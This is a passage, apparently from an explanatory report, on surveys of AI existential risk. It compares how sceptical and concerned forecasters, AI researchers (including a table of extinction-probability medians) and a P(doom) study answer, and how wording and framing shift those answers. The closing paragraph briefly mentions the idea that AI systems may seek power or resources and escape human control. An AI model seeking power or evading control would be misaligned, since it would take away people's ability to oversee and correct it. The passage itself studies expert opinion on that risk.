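The groups used the same definition of powerful AI and gave almost the same forecast for its arrival, but their risk estimates differed by a factor of more than 160. They disagreed about what would happen after it arrived, and they did not expect the next few years to settle the matter. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds, and one of the best they found would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The sample is tiny, and the organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to other experts.

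The definition of the harm mattered much more. When the question kept the same definition of AI but covered the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. The longer period and the broader list of harms each account for some of that agreement.

The survey of AI researchers points the same way. Grace and colleagues gave random groups three versions of a question about extinction, none of which mentioned AGI or human-level AI:

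| Cause of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of an AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The wording again produced inconsistent answers. Another question asked researchers to assume that machines can do every task, then to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 percent, the same as in two of the versions that assumed nothing about AI's level. Answers differed far more between researchers than between versions, with the middle half spanning a range 19 to 29 percentage points wide.

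The form of a risk question can affect the answers more than its wording, or any plausible change in the definition of AGI. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who did not.

Forecasting questions can ask about risk without mentioning AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's panel estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. By contrast, specialists in the METR survey were far more worried than superforecasters about a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The two surveys had different experts and deadlines,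 but their results suggest that forecasters disagree mainly about very large disasters.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about basic AI safety concepts. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals may all seek power or resources to achieve them. Two experts could agree on the definition of AGI and its arrival date and still belong to different camps.
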